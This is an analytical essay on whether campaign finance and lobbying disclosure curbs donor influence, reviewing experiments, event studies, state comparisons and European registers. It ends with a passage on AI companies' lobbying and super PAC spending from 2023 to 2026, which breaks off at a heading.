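Policy in the game was a number from 0 to 300. In each round, the human candidate and her one, two or three donors each had a favourite policy somewhere between 0 and 150. Her opponent was a computer that always chose 225. Donors could give only to the human candidate, and every 100 units they gave normally raised her chance of winning by one percentage point. The payoffs, which could not fall below zero for donors, were:

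candidate's payoff if she won = 6,000 − (chosen policy − her favourite)²

donor's payoff = 9,000 − gift − (winner's policy − donor's favourite)²

A candidate who lost the election got nothing. Suppose a candidate's preferred policy was 75 and her only donor's was 100. If she won and chose 75, the donor would lose 625 units. If she chose 85 instead, she would lose 100 units and the donor would lose 400 fewer.

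In a single round she would gain nothing by favouring the donor, because she already had the gift and her choice of policy could not affect the election. But the same people stayed together for 11 to 14 rounds without knowing when the series would end, so a favour in one round might bring a bigger gift in the next.

Fang and colleagues varied who could see the donors. Under full anonymity, the candidate saw only the total given. Under partial anonymity, she saw each donor's gift and favourite policy, but voters did not. Fang and colleagues consider this closest to current American practice, since donors can use 501(c)(4) groups to keep their identities from the public, while politicians learn those identities at private events. Under full transparency, voters could see the donors too.

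No one played the voters. Instead, a formula made gifts less useful under full transparency if they came from donors more extreme than the candidate:

percentage points gained per 100 units = 1 + (donor's favourite − candidate's favourite) ÷ 180

For a candidate at 75, a gift of 100 units was worth 1.14 points from a donor at 100 but only 0.75 points from a donor at 30.

The table shows how far candidates moved, on average, from their own favourite policy.

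| Condition | One donor | Two donors | Three donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full anonymity | 9.7 | 21.7 | 7.2 |
| Partial anonymity | 10.4 | 12.1 | 19.2 |
| Full transparency | 24.0 | 13.8 | 27.7 |

The 21.7 looks out of place. In three of the two-donor rounds, the candidate's favourite was low, at 7, 21 or 32. Candidates who could not see their donors apparently still wanted to reward them, but had to guess what they wanted. They seem to have guessed that the donors' favourites were higher than their own, and moved up. In two of those rounds, one donor wanted a lower number.

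A better test of favouritism is whether larger gifts brought larger moves. With one donor, candidates given an extra 1,000 units moved about 4 units further under partial anonymity and about 8 units further under full transparency. Under full anonymity they moved about 10 units less, perhaps because they took a generous gift as a sign that the donor already agreed with them. Candidates who could see their donors mostly moved towards them. Under full transparency they did more for extreme donors than for moderate ones, although the extreme donors' gifts won them fewer votes.

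This result is discouraging for disclosure, but the game left out much of what disclosure is supposed to do. In *Buckley*, the Supreme Court relied on the public noticing special favours after an election. Voters in the game discounted gifts from extreme donors, but they could not punish a candidate for the policy she chose once elected, so she could grant such favours without risking her seat.

Competition between donors reduced each donor's influence. With three donors, an individual's gift and favourite policy mostly had no detectable effect on the candidate's choice. Full anonymity was slightly better for voters than a ban on donations when there were one or two donors, but slightly worse when there were three. With three donors, full transparency was best for voters. The differences were at most about 2 percent.

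In a companion experiment, Fang, Shapiro and Zillante lowered the maximum gift (*Contribution Limits and Transparency in a Campaign Finance Experiment*, 2014). With strict limits and full transparency, donors' preferences no longer had a statistically significant effect on policy. The effect remained significant if voters could not see the donors or if donors could give large sums. Strict limits with full transparency resemble the system Congress designed in the 1970s more than the one in which super PACs now operate.

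### Hiding donors from politicians

If politicians reward donors they can identify, one remedy is to hide donors' identities from them. The law professors Bruce Ackerman and Ian Ayres proposed this in their 2002 book *Voting with Dollars*. Donors would give through the FEC, which would pass the money on without names. To stop a donor from revealing who they are by giving an unusual amount, such as $4,917, the agency would pay it out in random portions over several days. Each voter would also get a $50 voucher to give to candidates.

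Ackerman and Ayres compared anonymous donations to the secret ballot and called their proposal a secret donation booth. Once ballots became secret, parties that paid for votes could no longer check how people had voted, and vote buying declined. Similarly, a senator could not verify a lobbyist's claim that his client had given $5,000, because a lobbyist whose client had given nothing could say the same.

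A public donor list has the opposite effect, because the senator's staff can look up the gift. Noveck (2010), in *Campaign Finance Disclosure and the Legislative Process*, calls complete disclosure self-defeating because it helps candidates trace their money to particular people, who can then ask for favours. He would publish selected totals instead, so voters might learn that oil company employees had supplied a fifth of a campaign's money without learning their names. This plan would also have to keep the campaign from seeing who sent the cheques, which would require something like the booth.

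The obvious objection to an anonymous donation booth is that donors would find ways to identify themselves to politicians. Fang and colleagues give the example of a donor who volunteers for the campaign. The candidate would probably believe her if she mentioned that she had also given money. Politicians would then know who had donated while voters did not, and this partial anonymity was the worst arrangement for voters in the experiment with one or two donors. Fang and colleagues accept that full transparency may be the second-best choice if nobody can guarantee anonymity.

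About a dozen American states tried anonymous contributions in judicial elections in the 1970s. Many of those systems did not last long, and they left little data on whether donors kept their identities secret.

Independent spending is a bigger obstacle today. A senator will notice $5 million of advertisements praising her, and the group that paid for them can easily tell her who it represents. A booth that handled only gifts to candidates would hide the $3,500 contributions but not the $5 million in advertising. It would also remove the records that reporters and rival campaigns use.

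### What investors make of lobbying reports

The majority in *Citizens United* expected both citizens and shareholders to react to corporate political spending. Shareholders who dislike the spending can sell their shares or vote against the directors, but those who think lobbying is profitable may want more of it. Investors are therefore an uncertain check on influence.

Share prices offer one way to find out what investors expect. If lobbying makes companies money, and a new law makes lobbying less effective, the shares of companies that lobby should fall when investors learn that the law will pass. An event study measures the fall after removing the part that the wider market explains:

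abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual return when the market is flat, and β is how strongly the share tends to follow the market. If α is zero, β is 1.2 and the market rises 0.5 percent in a day, the share should rise 0.6 percent. If the share rises only 0.1 percent, its abnormal return is −0.5 percent. Researchers add up the daily abnormal returns over several days around the event.

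*How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby* applies this method to HLOGA, which President Bush signed on September 14, 2007. It covers 482 listed companies that reported lobbying between 2003 and 2007. Their shares fell by about 0.7 percent relative to the market over the three days around the signing, and by up to 1.4 percent over 21 days. Almost nothing similar happened around ten randomly chosen dates.

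However, the difference disappeared when the study compared these companies with others of similar size that did not lobby, and allowed for features such as share price and trading volume. Only the amount a company spent on lobbying was still linked to its losses. For each additional percentage point of its assets spent on lobbying, a company's shares fell by a further 1.9 percent over 11 days. Average spending was only 0.14 percent of assets, which implies a loss of about 0.27 percent.

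The timing also makes the result harder to interpret. The bill was public long before Bush signed it, but share prices did not react when a senator introduced it or when the Senate first passed it, and the fall around the House vote was not statistically significant. Because all 482 companies share one event date, other news that week could have affected them together. A credit crisis was under way, and the Federal Reserve cut interest rates by half a percentage point four days after the signing. The economists Borisov, Goldman and Gupta found that companies that lobbied lost value after Jack Abramoff's guilty plea in 2006, but they mentioned in an early draft that HLOGA itself had no clear effect.

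Even if the loss was real, it may have had little to do with disclosure. HLOGA also banned gifts from lobbyists, raised penalties, and made some former officials wait longer before they could lobby. Investors may have cared more about losing a well-connected former official than about the move from two disclosure reports a year to four. Total lobbying spending also kept rising until 2010, which suggests companies still found lobbying worthwhile.

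Some companies voluntarily disclose their political spending. The Center for Political Accountability, a nonprofit that campaigns for such disclosure, ranks S&P 500 companies each year by how much they reveal. The rankings make companies easier to compare, but they are weak evidence of how disclosure affects spending or share prices, because companies choose whether to disclose. Those whose donations would embarrass nobody have less to lose by disclosing them than those with poor reputations.

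Shareholders' response to better information would depend on whether political spending pays, and studies disagree. The HLOGA study cites work by Aggarwal, Meschke and Wang that links larger corporate donations to lower share returns and poorer corporate governance. It also cites Chen, Parsley and Yang, who found that the companies that lobbied most outperformed the market. Informed shareholders might therefore tell managers to stop wasting money, or ask why the company wasn't lobbying as hard as its competitors.

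### Lobbyists who read the register

People who work on policy have better reasons to read lobbying reports than most voters or investors. Crepaz (2020), in *To inform, strategise, collaborate, or compete*, surveyed more than 300 interest groups in Ireland, where a public register shows who lobbied which officials and on what subject. A small, well-defined set of organisations routinely consulted the register while lobbying. Group type and resources helped to explain which ones did.

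An environmental group might learn from the lobbying register that a cement company had spoken to a minister about a planning bill, and ask for its own meeting before the minister decided. It might also find another group with the same concern and share the work. But the cement company can also use the register to see which officials the environmental group has contacted, and prepare a response for them.

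A free public lobbying register should matter most to groups that can't afford to buy the information in it. A large trade association may already know who is meeting the minister, because it employs former officials who still talk to their old colleagues. A charity with three staff has no such network, and the register gives it some of the same knowledge. But someone has to check the register, notice the meeting and prepare a case while the decision is still open. A well-staffed association can do this every week, while the charity may not check until after the decision has gone against it.

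American lobbying reports are less useful to rival groups because reports filed under the Lobbying Disclosure Act do not name the officials contacted. A large lobbying firm can find out who they were through its contacts and phone calls, so the missing names probably hurt small groups more.

Officials can also use registers to find out who is approaching them and whom they have not yet heard from. Fitzpatrick and Coen (2025), in *How do policy-makers engage with lobbying registers?*, surveyed more than 400 elected and unelected officials in Ireland and France. Among those who answered the question, 57 percent of elected officials and 66 percent of unelected ones had visited their national register. Most of them visited only once or twice a year, and just two people said they looked every week.

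When Fitzpatrick and Coen asked what officials used the register for, 57 percent of respondents chose none of the listed purposes (such as learning about a group that had contacted them or seeing which issues attracted lobbying). Actual use may be even lower, because only 12 percent of the Irish officials and 6 percent of the French ones replied, and those who care about registers were probably more willing to respond.

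A few regular readers can still matter if they act on what they find. A rival group that spots a suspicious meeting in the register can tip off a reporter who might never have searched it otherwise. It can also lobby the same official, and the laboratory election suggests that such competition reduces each side's influence. Both responses require an organised opponent. A cement company and an environmental group will watch each other, but if a rule benefits five firms and costs each customer $6, all the lobbyists reading the register may work for the firms.

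## Whether policy becomes less tilted towards wealthy interests

Policy is the hardest of the five steps to study because so much besides disclosure affects it. A charity might spot a company's meeting in a lobbying register, get a meeting of its own, and still lose the vote. Most researchers compare American states, whose laws differ. The federal government offers less to compare because all federal lobbyists work under one set of laws, and changes in those laws coincide with many other political changes (Patrick Flavin, *Lobbying Regulations and Political Equality in the American States*, 2015).

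### How researchers score state laws

Researchers usually turn a state's laws into a score. *Lobbying Regulations and Unintended Consequences of Interest Group Influence* (Dorrell 2021) describes Adam Newmark's index of lobbying laws, which covers 18 provisions and runs from 0 to 18. *Lobbying regulation in the states revisited* (Newmark 2017) describes three kinds of rule: definitions of who counts as a lobbyist, reporting requirements, and bans on certain activities. So a state can gain one point by making lobbyists report more and another by banning gifts to legislators. An index may also count cooling-off periods, which make former legislators wait before they lobby. Christopher Witko's 22-point index of campaign finance laws similarly combines disclosure with contribution limits, spending limits and public funding.

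Adding up the points treats them all as equally effective. Suppose the true relationship, in some unit of political equality, were:

equality = 0 × disclosure points + 2 × points for limits

Suppose that each point for limits went with 2 units of equality and each point for disclosure with none. If the two kinds of points varied equally from state to state, a researcher who used only the total would find that each point went with 1 unit, and would wrongly credit disclosure with half the effect of limits. The researcher would get the same result if disclosure points went with 2 units and limits points with none, so the total cannot show which kind of rule matters.

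Separate scores for disclosure rules and bans would help only if enough states had one without the other. Strickland's *Incremental Lobby Reform* traces the history of lobbying laws in New York, Georgia and Michigan, where legislators started with registration or reporting and added most bans later. If other states followed the same order, few will have strict bans but weak disclosure.

An index based on the text of laws also misses enforcement. New York's score would have stayed the same when Mario Cuomo, as secretary of state in the years after Watergate, began enforcing the state's first lobbying law, which had gone unenforced for decades. His office sent back incomplete filings and collected the first penalties.

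Researchers don't agree on which states have strict lobbying laws. Lowery and Gray (1997), in *How some rules just don't matter*, compared two indices of lobbying law and found a correlation of only 0.169, which means that scores on one index account for about 3 percent of the variation in the other.

### Whose opinions policy follows

Flavin's study of lobbying laws asks whether policy is closer to the views of rich people than to those of poor people. He used national surveys from 2000, 2004 and 2008 to place citizens' ideology and state policy on one scale. If a state's policies sit at 6 on a ten-point scale, policy matches the views of a resident at 6 and is five points away from those of a resident at 1. He then estimated how this distance changed with income in each state:

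distance from state policy = a + b × income

A strongly negative b means policy is much closer to the views of richer residents. If b is near zero, income makes little difference. Flavin (2014), in *Citizens' opinions are represented more equally by elected officials*, reports that states with more restrictions, as measured by Newmark's index, had more equal representation. This association was larger than those for competitive elections or for having fewer business interest groups.

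Baylor University's *Wealthy Citizens Have More Clout in State Government* (2014) prints a ranking of 48 states from most to least equal in political representation. Michigan came 8th, New York 35th and Georgia 46th. Strickland chose the same three states partly because their political cultures differ. In Daniel Elazar's classification, Michigan's culture is "moralistic", meaning that voters see government as a way to solve shared problems and care about preventing corruption. New York's voters are supposedly more tolerant of patronage, and Georgia's culture values the existing social order. Three states are too few to prove much, but culture alone could have produced that order. Lowery and Gray cite research in which culture accounts for most of the differences in how strictly states regulate lobbying. A moralistic state might therefore have both strict laws and equal representation without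 one causing the other.

The ranking also looks imprecise. It puts South Dakota 4th and North Dakota 41st, a surprising gap between neighbours with similar politics.

Flavin reported one finding that directly favours disclosure. In an interview with the think tank Demos (McElwee, *How to Fight Oligarchy*), he said that of the three ways to regulate campaign finance (disclosure, limits on giving, and public funding), only disclosure requirements had a strong relationship with his measure of equal representation. Because this result is for disclosure alone, it avoids the problem of a mixed index. But it is a comparison between states, and strict disclosure laws may be another sign of a moralistic culture. He also gave no figure for the size of the relationship.

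In *Assessing the Impact of Legislative Lobbying Regulations on Interest Group Influence*, Ozymy (2010) compared all 50 state legislatures in 1995 and, to address the problem of culture, also examined changes between 1990 and 1995, when many states tightened their lobbying laws. In both comparisons, more regulation was associated with less interest-group influence. A state's culture changes little in five years, so it is unlikely to explain the second result.

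Mendlik (2025) notes in *Examining the Effects of State-Level Lobbying Regulations on Policy Outcomes* that Ozymy measured influence by surveying legislators about their perceptions. This measure is weak because legislators who have just voted for a reform may be inclined to believe it worked, and after a scandal few will want to admit that lobbyists are as powerful as ever.

Dorrell's master's thesis found the opposite. Across election reform, environmental policy and education policy, stricter lobbying rules were associated with more interest-group influence. Dorrell had expected new rules to provoke groups into organising, which would increase their influence, but the data did not support this explanation. States may instead tighten their rules because interest groups are already powerful.

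### Taxes, wages and welfare spending

Other studies look at policies that rich and poor people, or companies and workers, tend to disagree about. Flavin (2015), in *Campaign Finance Laws, Policy Outcomes, and Political Equality in the American States*, used spending data from 1977 to 2008 and found that states with stricter campaign finance laws spent larger shares of their budgets on public welfare overall and on cash assistance specifically.

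In a summary of the research, Flavin (2014) reports that a one-standard-deviation rise in the strictness score had a larger estimated effect on welfare spending than a similar rise in unemployment or in how liberal a state's citizens were. The effect was slightly smaller than that of a more liberal government. Strictness was unrelated to spending on police, highways, parks or sanitation, as one would expect if the laws mainly weakened wealthy donors. Flavin also found preliminary evidence that business supplied a smaller share of campaign contributions in states with stricter laws.

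Flavin's model gave each state its own baseline, so permanent differences between states such as Minnesota and Texas could not explain the result. But a change within a state might explain it, for example if voters elected reformers who both tightened campaign finance laws and raised benefits. Flavin reduced this problem by accounting for party control and the liberalism of the government.

The study provides little evidence about disclosure, which accounts for one of the six points in the score. The other five cover limits on gifts from individuals, limits on gifts from organisations, and three forms of public funding. Philipp (2013) notes that every state has a disclosure law, while only three have "clean elections" programmes, the most generous form of public funding. Once a state has a disclosure law, its score can change only through the other five items, so the results probably depend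 mostly on those.

Mendlik's undergraduate thesis compared the strictness of states' lobbying laws with six economic policies. States with stricter laws tended to have higher minimum wages and higher corporate taxes. They were also more likely to adopt California's vehicle emissions standards and less likely to have right-to-work laws, which weaken unions. Strictness had no significant relationship with the other two policies, occupational licensing and school choice. Democratic and Republican states also differ on the four policies with significant results, so the thesis is weak evidence that lobbying laws caused the differences.

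### Whether registration keeps groups out

Disclosure could make policy more tilted towards wealthy interests if the burden of registering drove small groups away. In 1993 Randall Holcombe, Margaret Brinig and Linda Schwartzstein argued that registration works as a barrier to entry, and that legislators benefit from it. In their account, legislators trade votes to pass bills that interest groups want. Legislators would rather deal with a few groups that want legislation badly than with many that care only a little, and burdensome rules screen out the groups that care less. Brinig and her colleagues predicted that legislators with fewer groups to satisfy would pass a smaller share of the bills they introduce, and found that this was true in states with stricter lobbying laws.

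Lowery and Gray objected that this study had assumed, without checking, that strict rules reduce the number of registered groups. They also doubted that legislators know or care who is registered, since legislators already know which groups are strong in their districts and which have contributed to their campaigns. To test the argument, Lowery and Gray used the number of organisations registered in each state in 1990:

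registered groups = a + b₁ × economy + b₂ × economy² + b₃ × party competition + b₄ × output per person + b₅ × strictness

The squared term allows the number of groups to level off as a state's economy grows. The analysis leaves out Florida, which had twice as many registered groups as any other state.

Stricter rules made no statistically significant difference to the number of groups. Taken at face value, the estimate implies that an otherwise average state would have 551 groups with lax rules and 525 with strict ones. The typical state had been adding about 23 groups a year, so the difference of 26 is little more than a year's growth. Lowery and Gray conclude that the rules hardly matter, and that culture may explain the earlier result about bills.

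Their data support a somewhat weaker conclusion. The estimate for b₅ was −3.9 with a standard error of 7.1, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the same comparison runs from about 120 fewer groups under strict rules to about 70 more. Strict rules might do nothing or might keep out a fifth of the groups. When Lowery and Gray used a different index of strictness, the estimate was positive but still not significant.

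The number of registered groups is also a poor guide to who is lobbying. Early registrants in Georgia included citizens campaigning for a ban on child labour. The legislature then raised the registration fee repeatedly, and registrations fell to four and eventually to none. Strickland attributes the fall more to poor enforcement than to the fee, because lobbyists carried on without registering. A fee that lobbyists can ignore does little to stop them lobbying, though it may deter volunteers who want to obey the law.

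### Disclosure compared with limits on conduct

Legislators' choices suggest that they find disclosure easier to accept than limits. The first version of Georgia's lobbying bill would have barred lobbyists from meeting legislators privately. The Senate's version dropped that provision, and the law that passed mainly required registration and expense reports. Strickland argues that disclosure disturbs legislators less because voters have to read the reports, agree on what is improper and organise a response, whereas a ban defines what is improper in advance. Lowery and Gray suggest that lobbying laws may be partly symbolic, letting legislators appear to respond to a scandal while changing little.

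Disclosure did seem to have some effect in Michigan, where a later law combined reporting with gift bans. Strickland cites evidence that the reporting requirements led legislators to accept fewer and cheaper meals and gifts. Interest groups had also thought the law worth fighting in court. However, the decline in gifts does not show that policy changed.

The best evidence on limits comes from *Citizens United*, which forced 23 states to drop bans on independent election spending by corporations. Fifteen of them had banned such spending by unions as well. Gilens, Patterson and Haines (2021), in *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy*, used the ruling as a natural experiment, since the states had not chosen to change their laws. They compared each affected state with a weighted mix of unaffected states, chosen so that the mix had closely followed the real state's policies from 2000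 to 2009:

effect of the ruling = actual policy − policy in the weighted mix

The table shows the average effect from 2010 to 2016. The researchers scored each policy from 0 to 100, and a negative effect means policy shifted towards what corporations or conservatives would want.

| Policy | All affected states | States that had banned only corporate spending |
|---|---|---|
| Top corporate tax rate | −2.8 | −5.6 |
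| Laws on suing for damages | −3.0 | −3.3 |
| Compulsory purchase of property | +2.1 | +3.7 |
| Abortion | −2.2 | −2.6 |
| Gun control | −0.4 | +0.5 |

Only the first two rows are statistically significant. The tax effect is a cut of about 4 percent in the average rate, or 8 percent in the eight states that had restricted only corporations, so a 7 percent rate would fall to roughly 6.7 or 6.4 percent. The gap widened over time, from less than one point on the scale in 2010 to about seven in 2016.

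Republicans gained many state legislatures in 2010, and a general conservative shift remains a possible explanation. Gilens and colleagues accounted for party control and point out that abortion and gun laws did not shift significantly. But the abortion estimate is about three-quarters the size of the one for lawsuits and is less certain, so it does not rule out such a shift. Earlier research produced mixed results. For example, Werner and Coleman found in 2012 that state bans on independent spending had no relationship with the minimum wage.

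The experiment is useful here because *Citizens United* removed the bans but allowed states to keep disclosure rules. Independent spending rose by 127 percent in the states that lost their bans, compared with 48 percent elsewhere, and policy apparently moved in corporations' favour. Whatever disclosure rules those states had did not prevent this, but the rules may have been weak. The spending figures cover only 15 states because the others lacked consistent reporting requirements over the period. The study is therefore good evidence that limits matter, but weaker evidence that thorough disclosure would have failed.

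Contribution limits and disclosure may also affect different donors. Kulesza (2018), in *The Effects of Campaign Finance Law on Donations to State Legislative Campaigns*, examined contributions to 65,928 candidates between 1999 and 2014. Business groups give to build long-term relationships with legislators, while ideological groups give to elect people who agree with them. The study found that disclosure, contribution limits and public funding had very different effects depending on the kind of donor.

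An average across all donors could therefore be misleading. Suppose a candidate gets $60,000 from business groups and $40,000 from ideological ones, and a disclosure law cuts only the ideological money, by a quarter. Total contributions fall by 10 percent, but the business share rises from 60 to 67 percent. A law that cut only the business money by a quarter would lower that share to 53 percent.

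### The European Commission's meetings

Since December 2014, European commissioners, their close advisers and the heads of the European Commission's departments have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists. The EU office of Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, counted 4,318 meetings in about the first six months. Roughly three-quarters were with corporate lobbyists and 18 percent with non-governmental organisations.

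These records can't show whether the business share of meetings changed when publication began, because no comparable list exists for earlier years. The new rule might have made access noticeably more equal if business lobbyists had previously held 85 percent of the meetings, but it might have made no difference if they had held 75 percent.

A fall in later years would be hard to interpret as well. The mix of visitors depends on what the Commission is working on, so a year of banking legislation will bring in more bankers. Companies could also switch to phone calls, or to junior officials who did not have to publish their meetings. In 2025 the Commission extended the duty to publish meetings to many more of its managers. That makes the totals harder to compare over time, but it could also provide the missing baseline, because researchers could request these managers' diaries from 2024 and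 see whether their meetings changed once they had to publish them.

### What a convincing test would need

A reform passed after a scandal can look effective even if it does nothing. Suppose a legislature normally sides with industry on 50 percent of disputed bills, but does so on 70 percent in a year that ends with arrests. It then passes a disclosure law, and the figure returns to 50. The law appears to have cut industry's success rate by 20 points, but the rate might have fallen without it. Comparisons between states can have the opposite problem and make reforms look less effective than they are. *Do State Campaign Finance Reforms Reduce Public Corruption?* notes that reforms may be a symptom of past corruption, in which case the states with the strictest laws may be those that had the worst problems.

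Disclosure laws also change too rarely to give researchers many cases. California has imposed contribution limits, removed them and imposed them again, and Missouri has gone through that cycle twice, according to a passage by Jeffrey Milyo that Flavin quotes. Disclosure laws seem more permanent. None of the three states Strickland studied formally repealed its lobbying law, although legislators found ways to weaken these laws, such as withholding money for enforcement.

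Recorded lobbying tends to rise when disclosure improves. Filings in New York jumped when Cuomo began to enforce the old law, and registrations in Michigan rose sharply once lobbyists knew that new rules were coming. Anyone who used filings to measure influence would have concluded that the reform had caused a surge in lobbying. *America's Crowded Statehouses* finds that term limits and lobbying regulations help explain why registered interest groups have hired more lobbyists since the late 1980s. Counts of lobbyists are therefore a poor way to judge lobbying laws, because the laws themselves affect the counts.

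A better test would change disclosure while leaving limits and penalties alone, for reasons unrelated to a scandal, and would measure policy without relying on lobbyists' reports. A legislature could run such a test by making lobbyists record every contact about every bill, then drawing lots when each bill is introduced to decide whether the public sees those records the next day or only after the final vote. Lobbyists would need to know the result of the draw in advance, because otherwise the fear of publicity would affect both groups of bills equally. Independent researchers could judge beforehand what the better-funded side wanted from each bill, and later check whether that side got what it wanted.

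The experiment would have to be large. If the better-funded side normally won half the time, and immediate publication cut that to 45 percent, researchers would need about 1,560 disputed bills in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That would probably take several legislatures or many years. Lobbyists might also move a clause from a bill with public records to one without them. Publication would then look effective even if the industry got everything it wanted.

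## AI companies' lobbying and election spending, 2023 to 2026

Few legislatures are likely to randomize the disclosure of their own lobbying records, but the AI industry offers a less controlled test of the same rules. Since 2023 its companies and investors have sharply increased their spending on lobbying and elections, while public distrust of AI has grown. Some of the industry's donors want lighter regulation and others want stricter rules, so both sides have had wealthy backers.

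### How many people lobby on AI

In 2025, 3,570 people reported lobbying the federal government on AI issues at least once, according to *Generative Influence*, a report for the watchdog group Public Citizen (Tanglis and O'Grady 2026). The report counted them by searching House lobbying filings for mentions of artificial intelligence, data centers or autonomous vehicles.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
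|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbyists who reported AI issues | 1,332 | 2,210 | 3,101 | 3,570 |
| Share of all federal lobbyists | 11% | 17% | 24% | 26% |
| Clients | 304 | 594 | 821 | 1,024 |
| Lobbyist–client pairings | 1,672 | 3,555 | 4,792 | 6,110 |

A lobbyist with five AI clients counts once in the first row and five times in the last. Companies and their trade groups made up 82 percent of the lobbyist-client pairings in 2025, and unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients made up the rest. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Intuit, which sells tax software, had 51, more than Amazon.

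The number of lobbyists who report working on AI is a better guide to how many industries have an interest in it than to how hard they lobby on it. A hospital lobbyist who mentions AI once in a filing about Medicare counts as much as someone who works on a single AI bill all year.

Keyword searches also miss some lobbying. The official forms have no category for AI, so filers describe it in their own words under another heading. A company that writes "energy infrastructure" may be lobbying about data centers, but Tanglis and O'Grady could not count that lobbying. Other work does not appear in the filings at all. For example, the consulting firm of a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission represents data center companies in the rule-making discussions of PJM, which runs the wholesale electricity market in all or part of 13 states.

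Broader searches bring in irrelevant filings. The blogger cainhillier found in *Feeling the Elephant* that "safety" matched both child protection and the control of advanced AI. Most of the early matches for federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws, concerned banks. Even a relevant filing may not show how much of a lobbying firm's time went to AI. At the end of 2024, Microsoft reported paying one firm $60,000, and a single entry in the filing covered AI, cloud computing, supply chains, online liability, privacy and government surveillance.

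In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, according to Financial Times figures in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, about the same as in earlier years. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, the most of any large technology company.

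POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) put the combined third-quarter spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million, up 61 percent from a year earlier and 23 percent from the second quarter. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. But Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.17 million in the second quarter and that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia, so the three probably spent no more than about $5 million. Payments to outside lobbying firms may explain the gap. A company includes these payments in its own total and the firm reports them again as income, so adding up both sets of filings counts them twice.

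Election money soon exceeded lobbying spending. In the first three months of 2026, 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations spent $20 million on lobbying, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). In one day that February, two investors gave $25 million to one super PAC.

### Two networks and their money

Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, heads a network that opposes strict AI regulation and wants one national framework to override state laws. Its main donors are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The network copied its strategy from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections, helping allies in both parties and attacking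 critics.

Public First, which supports stronger safeguards, started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Its funders include Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Each network has a super PAC for Democratic races, another for Republican races, and a 501(c)(4) group that does not have to name its donors.

The public can fairly easily trace money into Leading the Future. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in an online tracker of FEC data, shows that Andreessen gave the super PAC $12.5 million on August 22, 2025. Leading the Future pooled that with other gifts and passed about $20 million to Think Big, its super PAC for Democratic races. Think Big (2026) reported in a June filing that it paid Lantern Production Consultants $257,785.23 for digital work. The public cannot trace the money further because the filing does not identify anyone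 Lantern paid to make or place advertisements.

Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the Public First network's 501(c)(4) group, according to Koltai's (2026) Bellingcat investigation, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. Public First Action then gave $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, the super PAC for Democratic races, and $7.9 million to its Republican counterpart, Defending Our Values. The super PACs' filings name only Public First Action, so the public knows about Anthropic's gifts because Anthropic announced them, and another donor could have given as much anonymously.

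Anthropic gave the group millions of dollars on the condition that the money not go towards elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (The Intercept, 2026). Outsiders can't check whether the group complied, because it does not have to publish its spending. The condition may also limit election spending less than it seems to, because if the gift pays for the group's policy work, the group can spend more of its other money on super PACs.

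The super PAC Leading the Future gave $5 million to its own 501(c)(4) group, Build American AI, in 2025 and had to report the payment. Build American AI can run advertisements about a candidate's record on AI. If they avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the group only has to tell the IRS once a year how much it raised in total.

### How much Leading the Future raised

Leading the Future said its network raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. NOTUS (2026), a Washington news site, compared that figure with the year-end FEC filings. The filings showed that the main super PAC had raised $50.3 million and its two affiliates had received another $750,000 from outside donors, about $51 million in total.

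That leaves about $74 million that the filings do not show. The network's figure included its nonprofits, and it may also have included gifts that donors had promised but not yet made. The network claimed $70 million in the bank and its super PACs reported about $50 million, so the nonprofits probably held roughly $20 million.

Later filings accounted for more of the network's claimed $125 million, but not all of it. By the last weeks of the campaign, the tracker listed $80.8 million raised by the network's super PACs. Koltai attributes the full $125 million to FEC filings, but other figures are closer to the tracker's total. The main super PAC had spent about $52 million and the network's super PACs had about $34 million left, which adds up to at most $86 million. The public can therefore verify about $81 million, and the only source for the rest is the network itself.

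### The complaint about two Delaware companies

Lantern is one of two companies named in a complaint to the FEC dated May 5, 2026. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) accuses Think Big and American Mission (Leading the Future's super PAC for Republican races) of hiding information about their spending on vendors, rather than about their donors.

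By then the super PAC Think Big had paid 96.8 percent of its spending to Lantern, and another super PAC, American Mission, had paid 94.4 percent to Summit Ridge Media Group, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*. Lantern and Summit Ridge were months old. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reported that their owners registered them in Delaware on the same day and gave mail centers as their addresses. Campaign Legal Center argues that such new companies could not have provided everything the super PACs bought from them, and that federal law requires the super PACs to name whoever did the work.

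Payments to the two companies later passed $30 million, according to The Intercept's analysis, which Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises. Leading the Future says its methods are legal. The FEC had no quorum, so it could not rule on the complaint before the election.

The missing vendor names matter less than missing donor names would, but investigators can use vendor names to check whether a super PAC is independent. A consultant who works for both the super PAC and the candidate could pass plans between them. Campaign Legal Center suspects that consultants stayed unnamed to avoid criticism for working with the AI industry, or pressure from politicians who expect them to serve only one party.

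### The Bores primary

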